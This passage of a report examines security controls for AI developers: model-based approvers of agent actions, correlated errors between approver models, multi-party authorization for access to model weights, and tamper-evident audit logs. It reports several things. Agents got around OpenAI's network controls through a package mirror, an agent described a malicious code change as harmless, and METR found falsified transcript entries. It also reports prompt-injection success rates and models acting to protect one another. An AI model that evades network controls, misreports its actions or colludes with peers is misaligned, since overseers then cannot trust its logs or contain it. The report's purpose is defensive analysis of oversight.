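The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage reduces false alarms but adds misses. A two-key rule has the opposite effect, because either key holder can block an action.

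Because the sample has only 52 cases of overreach, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test, with an 81% miss rate across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files, and those edits weren't checked. Ambiguous requests are the hardest kind, so 81% is a poor guide to everyday use, though internal agents do get such requests.

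In OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what this agent should block, including sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials and broadly weakening security. OpenAI uses the system for its own work, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and Auto-review refused 7 of the other 720. Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

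In synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code or send data out. It caught 90.2% of injections when those that aimed to delete or tamper with data were also counted, though Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

A test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, was less favorable. Prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with no approver and in 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which has since released a new version. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but the same models resisted more than 99.9% of attacks without it, so the test provides little evidence about Anthropic's classifier.

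Models also review code. An OpenAI speaker said in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories. The blog post *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that an automatic reviewer merged more than 331,000 changes at Meta, and that these changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of human-reviewed code. This comparison probably overstates the reviewer's reliability, because a system that sorts changes by risk would leave the riskier ones to people.

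### How much a second approver adds

Suppose an action goes ahead only if two approvers both allow it, and each misses a harmful action with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². In general, the probability is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one approver's miss reveals nothing about the other's and 1 if they always miss the same actions. The second term is the covariance of the two misses, which is their correlation multiplied by the variance of a single miss, *p*(1 − *p*).

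If each approver misses 10% of harmful actions (*p* = 0.1), both miss 1% when their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5 (*ρ* = 0.5). The second approver therefore catches 90% of the first one's misses in the first case, but only 45% in the second.

Using better approvers doesn't solve this. If each misses 1% and *ρ* is still 0.5, about 0.5% gets past both, 50 times the rate for independent approvers. When *p* is small, the second approver also misses a share close to *ρ* of what the first one misses, however good the two are.

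The same reasoning applies to an agent and a single approver, because an agent that proposes a harmful action in good faith has already missed the harm.

If the approvers' miss rates differ, say *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

In Anthropic's experiment, human testers and a classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers missed 910, the classifier missed 116, and both missed 110. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 100, so the correlation *ρ* is only about 0.09. But a second approver has to be good at catching harm as well as independent, and adding the testers would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

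### Evidence on shared errors

Software engineers encountered this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. The method assumes that programs written by separate teams will fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, each working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran one million more tests on every version.

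Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, but their result shows that having programmers work separately isn't enough to prevent shared mistakes when some parts of a problem mislead almost everyone.

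Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. For another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Other things being equal, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so using models from different developers removes few of the shared errors.

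This measure doesn't translate directly into *ρ*, because two approvers that can only allow or refuse always give the same wrong answer when both miss. The relevant measure for approval is how often their misses coincide. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a score that is 0 when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, the score rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

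Two studies from 2026 measured *ρ* itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth is

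*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which comes to about 2.2 for this panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Kohli's panel of nine models was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those. If the panel had sent only its disagreements to a person, that person would have received 681 items, and the 29 unanimous errors would have gone through unreviewed. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a panel judging agents' actions might split less often, but a person who saw only its disagreements would still miss every unanimous error.

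Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of 400 pairs on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). On 300 pairs about safety, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Across the six leading models in the study, errors by models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

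The errors of these leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading models were wrong on about 11% of the 400 pairs and the open-weight models on about 34%. By the formula for unequal miss rates, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of pairs, compared with about 4.8% for a leading model and an open-weight one, so the open-weight model would be a slightly better second approver despite being much weaker.

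It would also refuse far more harmless actions, and someone would have to deal with those refusals. But a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending internal code to a competitor. Before choosing one, the company should test both models on its own agents' requests, because picking the better response is a different task from spotting a harmful command.

### Misleading inputs and favoritism

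Approvers can fail together because they share blind spots, but a single misleading input can also fool all of them, even if their errors are usually weakly correlated. The studies above measured errors when nobody was trying to deceive the models. An attacker can look for text that deceives every approver, and the correlation between their errors on that request could be close to 1.

Giving approvers different evidence should help more here than using different models. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's messages, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive web pages, files or other tool results, where injected text usually arrives. When Anthropic tried including all this material, the classifier did worse on overreach. Without it, however, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job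 it is trying to delete.

Delegation can mislead an approver even when there is no attacker. When one agent gives work to another, its instruction appears in the second agent's session as though it came from the user, so everything that follows looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction at the handoff, while the user's original request is still visible, and review the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first agent.

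Approvers can also favor work produced in their own conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one. The models were more lenient in the original conversation, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve code written to follow an injected instruction as they were in a new conversation.

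The bias also made the ratings less informative. In a new conversation, working code got a higher rating than failing code 99% of the time, but only 89% of the time when a model rated its own code in the response that produced it. Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and giving it more time to reason didn't help much either. A second instance should therefore start in a new conversation, though this won't remove the blind spots it shares with the first.

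Using a different model as the approver doesn't fully prevent favoritism. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and all nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model with 41% accuracy above a Llama model with 51% accuracy. This can happen without any preference for similar models, because a judge that would make the same mistake will mark it as correct.

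Researchers have also studied deliberate collusion between models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models can act to protect one another. Correlations between models' honest mistakes can't show how likely such collusion is. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review should not count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

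### When a model counts as a separate party

Approval by a model is a clear improvement for routine actions that people would otherwise approve without careful review. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so some of the difference may have other causes, but the result is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward from careful manual approval.

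Auto mode and Auto-review both approve actions in the user's place and treat the user's explicit request as a reason to allow a risky action, so neither provides the second party that separation of duties requires. A disloyal employee could get a risky action approved by asking for it. Anthropic has added some rules that no request can override, but the employee can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves. To restrain employees, a company needs a gate on the system they are trying to reach, with an approver they can't replace.

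Under the rule in the section on dividing duties, Ben's agent could approve the work of Ann's agent if the two ran on different models. That rule is too lenient given the evidence on shared errors, because a different model, even from another developer, may make most of the same errors. The company should first test the two models by planting harmful requests and counting how many both would allow. If none of 300 gets past both models, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would. It can't assume the same for requests unlike those in the test.

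The approving model also needs a clean session and evidence that doesn't come from the author. Its refusal has to stop the action, even if the other approver approves it. Neither the author nor the author's operator should control its instructions or settings. Claude Code has a modest safeguard of this kind. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't switch off permission checks, and a file that tries to makes the session start in manual mode.

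A model that meets these conditions can reasonably count as a separate party for catching mistakes in work that the company can undo. If the concern is that the models may be misaligned, or if the damage would be permanent, at least one required approver should be a person. A model can still have a veto in addition to the human approval. The veto can't let more harm through unless the person reviews less carefully because the model has already approved. The company can reduce that risk by hiding the model's verdict until the person has decided.

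## Multi-party authorization for access to model weights

The theft of a model's weights does permanent damage because the company can't recall a copy from someone else's computer. The thief can run the model without safeguards and retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that employees must get someone else's approval before accessing sensitive weights, and that the access expires automatically.

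### One access, from request to expiry

Suppose Ann, an engineer, has to convert a new model's weights to a more compact number format so that the model can run on different chips. A strict procedure would go like this:

1. Ann names the model, the program she wants to run and the time she needs, and gives a reason. She proves her identity by touching a physical security key.
2. Ben, a colleague who isn't working on the conversion, checks that the reason is genuine and that the program does only what Ann says. He approves the request with his own key.
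3. The system issues a scoped credential that works for two hours on that one model.
4. The program runs in a restricted environment with no internet connection, from which Ann can't copy files to her laptop. The converted weights go straight into another protected store.
5. When the two hours are up, the credential stops working and the system deletes any temporary copies. The audit log keeps the request, the approval and the commands.

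An attacker who has taken over Ann's account now has to take over Ben's too, or deceive him. If Ann herself is disloyal, she has to tell a colleague what she is about to do.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar procedure. Any employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The document doesn't specify how long a permission lasts, who may approve it, or whether the approver sees the code.

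The time limit ends Ann's access but doesn't undo anything she did with it, so it would offer little protection if she could copy the weights out in the first minute of her two hours. Approval is therefore most useful against a stolen account, while the restricted environment does more to stop a disloyal employee with a plausible reason for access. Copying weights to another site should need its own request, since permission to work on a file doesn't have to include permission to move it.

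### Running a model without access to its weights

Most agents in an AI company need only a model's answers, which a separate service can return, as it did for the agent repairing the evaluation script. The same approach works for much of the more technical work:

| Task | What the agent needs | Who or what has access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model or using it to write code | Answers to prompts | The service that runs the model |
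| Studying how a model works inside | The numbers it computes for a given input | A service that returns those numbers |
| Training | A job that reads and updates the weights | The job, under its own credential |
| Converting weights to another format | A program that reads one file and writes another | The program, in a restricted environment |
| Moving a model to a new datacenter | A finished transfer | A transfer service, after people approve the copy |

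An agent that can change the training code can make the training job do anything the job's credential allows, which may include copying the weights elsewhere. This is another reason for the launch approval to cover the exact code. The job should also have no network connections it doesn't need.

A company can cut off access to a model when people use it through an interface. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's programming interface and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks without filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the flaw in its access controls from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody had taken any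 weights. If the contractors had copied them, they could have kept using the models after Anthropic closed their access.

The case also shows that hiding the weights is not enough to make an interface safe. For those two weeks, the contractors could do much of what a thief could do with a copy of the weights. Someone with enough access can also use the model's answers to train an imitation of it, a technique called distillation.

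### How many people should have to agree

Many vaults and encryption systems use a *k*-of-*n* rule, under which any *k* of *n* key holders can open the lock together. If an attacker compromises each holder independently with probability *p*, the chance that the attacker has enough keys is

*P* = Σ *C*(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where *C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. Suppose *p* is 5%. With ten holders, the chance that all of them are still trustworthy is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a lock that needs one key has a 40% chance of failing. The table compares ten holders with a hundred:

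| Keys needed | Chance the attacker has enough, 10 holders | Chance the attacker has enough, 100 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 88% |

The 5% figure is illustrative, and it is high for a well-run company. But the second column shows how much protection a company loses if any one of a hundred colleagues is allowed to approve a request. Reducing the number of eligible approvers can matter more than requiring another signature.

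These figures assume that honest holders never approve a fraudulent request. With ten holders and two keys, the chance that the attacker controls exactly one holder is 31.5%. If an honest colleague approves the attacker's request half the time, the total risk rises from 8.6% to about 24% (0.086 + 0.315 × 0.5).

The key holders' risks may also be correlated, just as errors are correlated between models that review each other's work. If there is a 1% chance that a single flaw in the company's laptops compromises all ten holders, requiring more keys cannot reduce the risk below 1%.

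Requiring all ten keys would make theft hardest, but it would also stop legitimate work whenever any holder was unreachable. If each holder is independently reachable 80% of the time, all ten are reachable only about 11% of the time, while at least three are reachable more than 99.9% of the time.

A company can enforce a *k*-of-*n* rule with software that counts approvals, but an administrator who can edit the software can change the rule. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir described in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), enforces the rule mathematically. The company encrypts the weights and splits the decryption key into *n* shares, so that any *k* shares recover the key and fewer reveal nothing about it.

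If the key is the number 42 and the rule needs two shares, the company draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as *y* = 42 + 7*x*. It gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line, such as (1, 49), (2, 56) or (3, 63). Any two points determine the line and so the key, but a single point could lie on a line crossing the axis at any height. A rule that needs three shares uses a parabola, and rules that need more use higher-degree curves. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

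Once the holders have combined their shares, whoever has the full key can decrypt every copy it protects. Tamper-resistant hardware can reduce this risk by assembling and using the key without revealing it. Secret sharing is also better suited to backups and master keys than to models in constant use. It is a poor fit for those models because they run on thousands of machines, and each machine would have to wait for three people whenever it restarted.

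### Limiting how fast weights can leave

If an attacker gets past the approvals, the size of the weights is itself a defense. The time needed to send a file is

*t* = 8*S* / *r*,

where *S* is its size in bytes and *r* the speed in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A thief willing to accept some loss of quality could compress it to about a quarter of that. These are the transfer times under different limits on outgoing traffic:

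| Limit on outgoing data | Full model, 2 terabytes | Compressed model, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A speed limit gives the security team time to respond, which helps only if the team notices the theft. To stop a transfer that takes *T* seconds to detect, the limit has to be below 8*S* / *T*. In July 2026, 12 days after its agents got back onto the internet, OpenAI discovered what they were doing. With detection that slow, protecting the compressed model would require a limit just under 4 megabits per second, which is slower than an ordinary home connection.

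The limit also has to apply to the total data sent out by all routes, or a thief could send part of the file through each. Exempting legitimate large transfers, such as delivering a model to a cloud provider, makes this harder.

Anthropic had "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025 but did not publish the speeds. It expected eventually to set them low enough that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems. The work had already helped because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company and why. But network limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or misusing the model from inside.

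### How developers' rules have changed

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI and recommended it for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. Nobody would have standing access to critical environments. Employees would have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic was still implementing the control at the time. It argued that even young AI companies could manage it and suggested that governments require it of companies that sell to them.

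In 2024, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their standard operations |
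| SL5 | The same organizations when the target is a top priority |

RAND's recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing how many people have access, and strengthening the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model.

OpenAI described its own controls that year in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. A service called AccessManager sends each request to the approvers named in the company's policy. Access to storage that holds research model weights needs multi-party approval, and permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. The network blocked outgoing traffic to destinations that weren't on an approved list. Two years later, agents in OpenAI's research environment got around its network controls through the package mirror. A company with a sound approval process for weights can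 therefore still be vulnerable through a service that nobody considered sensitive.

Anthropic's 2025 document covered AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards the company activated when it released Claude Opus 4, including more than 100 new security controls. Several protect the code that enforces the others, since an attacker who can't get a request approved might try to edit the approval software instead. Some code changes need additional reviews, every change must carry a cryptographic signature, and designated teams own the most critical files. Cloud partners must have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and approval for access to deployed models. Anthropic listed resolving and reducing exceptions to its controls among its next steps, so some exceptions evidently remained.

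Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under its own plans, Anthropic will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, though the specifics may change. Two-party authorization is one of those protections, so Anthropic could replace it with something it considers at least as strong.

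The recommendations for the industry go further, calling for security roughly at RAND's SL4 once a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, because a developer that stops to meet them may be overtaken by less careful ones. It promises to delay development if necessary, either when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead or when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards.

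The policy also replaced lists of required controls with a demand for strong arguments that a model is safe. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic itself decides which arguments are good enough, and concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. The objection also applies to weight security, because "roughly in line with" SL4 leaves much more room for interpretation than a rule that a second person must approve each access, which an employee can tell was followed or not.

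Anthropic's plans for isolating its models have become more ambitious during 2026. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototypes and planned to soon run models for use in isolated environments. It had also added physical security goals because it is building more of its own datacenters.

Limits on reading weights don't address tampering. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the danger that an attacker might alter a model after training to sabotage the company's work. In a related project, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

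### How other developers' promises compare

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* also cover weight security. The table uses their 2025 editions. Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

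| Developer and edition | What it promises | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | To maintain or improve the ASL-3 controls | Theft by most attackers | A company plan whose details may change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security from about SL2 to SL4, rising with capability | Models that reach set capability thresholds | Recommended levels, with a warning that they achieve less if others don't adopt them |
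| OpenAI, April 2025 | Layered security and least-privilege access | Models rated High or above | A requirement, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | Access only for a core research team, or for a few experts at the highest risk | Models rated high or critical risk | At critical risk, protection against theft as far as feasible and commercially practicable |
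| xAI, August 2025 | Security that stops a motivated non-state attacker | Critical information about its models | Described as already in place |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Access to weights mainly for core research, safety and security teams | Its most capable models | A commitment, with the exact measures left open |

Some of these promises, including Meta's and Microsoft's, concern a procedure or a group of people. Google DeepMind and xAI instead promise a result, defined by the attacker they expect to stop. A promised result is more valuable if the company achieves it, but a restriction on who has access is much easier to audit. Anthropic's ASL-3 document contains both kinds of promise, which is partly why critics could challenge it in detail.

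### The dispute over insiders

Two-party control mainly restrains people who can request access to model weights. On May 14, 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic changed its policy and no longer promised that the standard would protect against these people. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The new version divided insiders by access rather than skill. A "basic" insider had neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider had standing access or could request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who could request access was therefore "sophisticated" and outside the standard's scope. Anthropic still applied two-party control to these employees, but no longer had to show that its controls would stop a determined thief among them.

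Anthropic gave two reasons in the policy's change log. First, the chemical and biological threats that concerned it at this level involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic considered this more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. Second, the threats from automated AI research mostly involved sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which doesn't require stealing weights.

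The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one thief can publish the weights and give many people a model without safeguards. The second is reasonable within limits, but it makes controls on internal agents more important.

In November 2025, Habryka (2025) extended the argument to cloud companies in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own datacenters, and ASL-3 was supposed to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams. But if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

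Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to every deployment environment, including the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the May change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He counted people with authorized access at a partner company as insiders, and doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve such a theft.

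Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that on the broader reading, the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people rather than 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access. He later said that he had understood "sophisticated" insiders to be people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to "systems that process" them.

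Under that explanation, technicians who can reach a machine but aren't authorized to access the weights don't count as sophisticated insiders, so the standard does promise protection against them. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic provided this protection, but said the judgment wasn't his to make. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its own operators can't read customers' data. Habryka replied that people with physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such designs.

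Neither side published evidence that would settle whether the protections were strong enough, so the claim of a breach remains unproven. But the wording was poor, since it left a senior employee unsure whom it covered. The dispute also shows a limit of multi-party authorization, which is that a technician at a cloud company can open a server without submitting a request to Anthropic. Stopping that technician takes hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs, and physical security that the cloud company can't secretly suspend.

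### Insiders up to the chief executive

Version 3 of the policy drops the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends ensuring that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require a usage policy for employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, with controls or monitoring to prevent them from getting around it. The recommendation covers misuse of internal tools and unauthorized changes to a model as well as theft.

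An ordinary two-person rule offers little protection against a chief executive, who can promote, dismiss or replace the approver. If all ten key holders report to the same person, their decisions aren't independent, and the earlier arithmetic doesn't apply. At least one required approver would have to be someone the chief executive can't remove, such as a board appointee. Someone outside the chief executive's control would also have to administer the rule.

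The recommendation allows "controls and/or monitoring", so a company could argue that monitoring alone is enough. Monitoring may be enough for misuse that takes weeks, but an alert can't recover weights that have already left the company. The recommendation is also one of the industry-wide ones that Anthropic doesn't promise to meet unilaterally. Anthropic itself aims to centralize records of critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble by January 1, 2027.

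The policy treats rival developers differently. Under it, security against theft should be calibrated to the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and companies inside the regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google were part of such a regime, the threat model would largely exclude Habryka's scenario, although it would be no harder to carry out.

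### Agents as requesters and approvers

Neither the ASL-3 document nor version 3.4 of the policy names AI agents among those who may request or approve access to weights. The ASL-3 procedure refers to "any employee" and a "second party". Meta's and Microsoft's policies describe those who may have access as teams and experts, which presumably means people.

AI also appears in other roles in these documents. Version 3.4 lists both humans and AI systems as insiders whose behavior the company should check for in its logs. In 2024, OpenAI used GPT-4 in AccessManager to suggest narrower roles to employees looking for access, and people checked the suggestions. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes in the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, mostly changes to less sensitive files and small updates to code that reviewers had already approved. This review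 may matter more than it sounds, because an author could hide a harmful change in an update after approval.

An agent can prepare a request under Anthropic's procedure but can't complete it alone, because that requires touching a physical security key. The agent could still use the access after approval. If it runs under Ann's login, it shares her two hours of access, even though Ben approved only Ann. The permission should therefore go to one named program rather than to everything in her session.

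When the agent itself needs access, Ann can't be the independent approver, since the agent works for her. A cautious company would require both Ann to confirm that the task needs the weights and Ben to approve the exact program. A model's approval shouldn't replace either person's.

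## Audit logs of what agents did

After Ann's two hours of access to the weights end, the audit log is the company's only way to find out what her program did with them. The log also covers the many smaller actions that needed no approval. But if Ann is running several agents, an ordinary server log may show only that her account opened a file, not which agent opened it.

### What an entry should contain

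Suppose the agent repairing the evaluation script suspects a faulty setting on the computing cluster. It gets half an hour of access to rerun one job with that setting changed. A usable entry for the rerun would hold the following:

| Field | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 | To put events on different systems in order |
| Agent | The running program, eval-repair-4471 | To tell it from other agents on the same model |
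| Model version | The exact release, with its standing instructions | To find what else a faulty version did |
| Person responsible | Ann | To know who can explain or stop the work |
| Task | Repair the crashed evaluation script | To judge whether the action was in scope |
| Credential | The half-hour permission's identifier | To know which access to revoke |
| Action | Reran job 88 with one named setting changed | To establish what happened |
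| Result | Finished without an error | To tell an attempt from a completed change |
| Approval | Ben, 14:25, for this job and setting | To check that the approval matches the action |

The log entry identifies the credential but must not contain it, because anyone who can read the log could then use it. The system should also record refused actions, because an approval gate has to count them. It should record reads as well as writes, because a log of writes alone would not show that someone had stolen data by copying it.

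Most of these fields predate agents. Under the NIST catalogue, audit records should include the kind of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. Records of agents' actions also need the model version, the task and the link from a running program to a person. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists traceable identity and auditability as separate principles for managing agents, and a company needs both. Bashi AI, for example, had a record of every approval but could not tell an engineer's decisions from those of agents using his account.

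Such entries need little storage. At a kilobyte each, the billion agent decisions that Anthropic analyzed from August would take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Transcripts, which also contain the agent's reasoning and what it read, take up far more space. Reading either kind of record takes more work than storing it.

### Who writes the record

The system that carries out an action should write the log entry. For the rerun, that is the scheduler, the program that starts jobs on the cluster. An agent's own account may be wrong because the agent misread an error message, or it may be deliberately false. According to METR, one agent in the Hugging Face incident proposed a malicious change to a private code repository and described it as something harmless.

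METR also estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it studied contained entries that agents had falsified. Every case it found was a small experiment and easy to spot. It looked for subtler falsification and found none, but said that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript.

Transcripts are still worth keeping because they can show why an agent did something, which a scheduler doesn't record. The two records are most useful together. If a transcript shows a harmless command and the cluster's log shows a different one, the investigator can start with that discrepancy.

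Log entries should go immediately to a separate machine where neither agents nor their operators can alter them. By July 19, agents at OpenAI had administrator control of the package mirror that held their messages to one another, and OpenAI didn't copy those messages until July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages by then, partly because every attempt it saw had failed, but it could not rule this out.

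*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends protecting the monitor and its records from agents that help run a test as well as from the agents being tested. It also recommends "silent" monitoring, in which findings go to people through a separate channel and never to the agent, because an agent that knows it is being watched may behave differently. The disadvantage is that the findings can't be used to correct the agent's behavior during the run.

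An October 19, 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic, meaning the pieces of text that its models process and produce. A signature lets a recipient detect any later alteration. So far the signatures have caught one very rare and harmless glitch. They can't detect lies, because a model's false statement would also carry a valid signature.

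### Hash chains and the people who run the log

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each entry includes the hash, or short fingerprint, of the one before:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose a log records how many files an agent deleted. As a toy hash, triple the previous hash, add the new number and keep the last two digits. Someone then changes the second entry from 40 to 4:

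| Entry | Files deleted | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40, changed to 4 | 36 + 40 = 76 | 36 + 4 = 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 228 + 5 = 233, so 33 | 120 + 5 = 125, so 25 |

To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every later hash, and anyone who noted the original 33 will see that it has become 25. A forger could easily get around this toy hash, since changing 40 to 140 would also give 76. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

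The hash chain exposes tampering only if someone has a trustworthy copy of a recent hash. Otherwise, an administrator with full control of the log could rewrite the whole chain or cut off its latest entries undetected. A company can prevent this by sending the newest hash every minute to a system that other staff run. Even then, the chain can't reveal an action that no system logged, or an entry that was false from the start.

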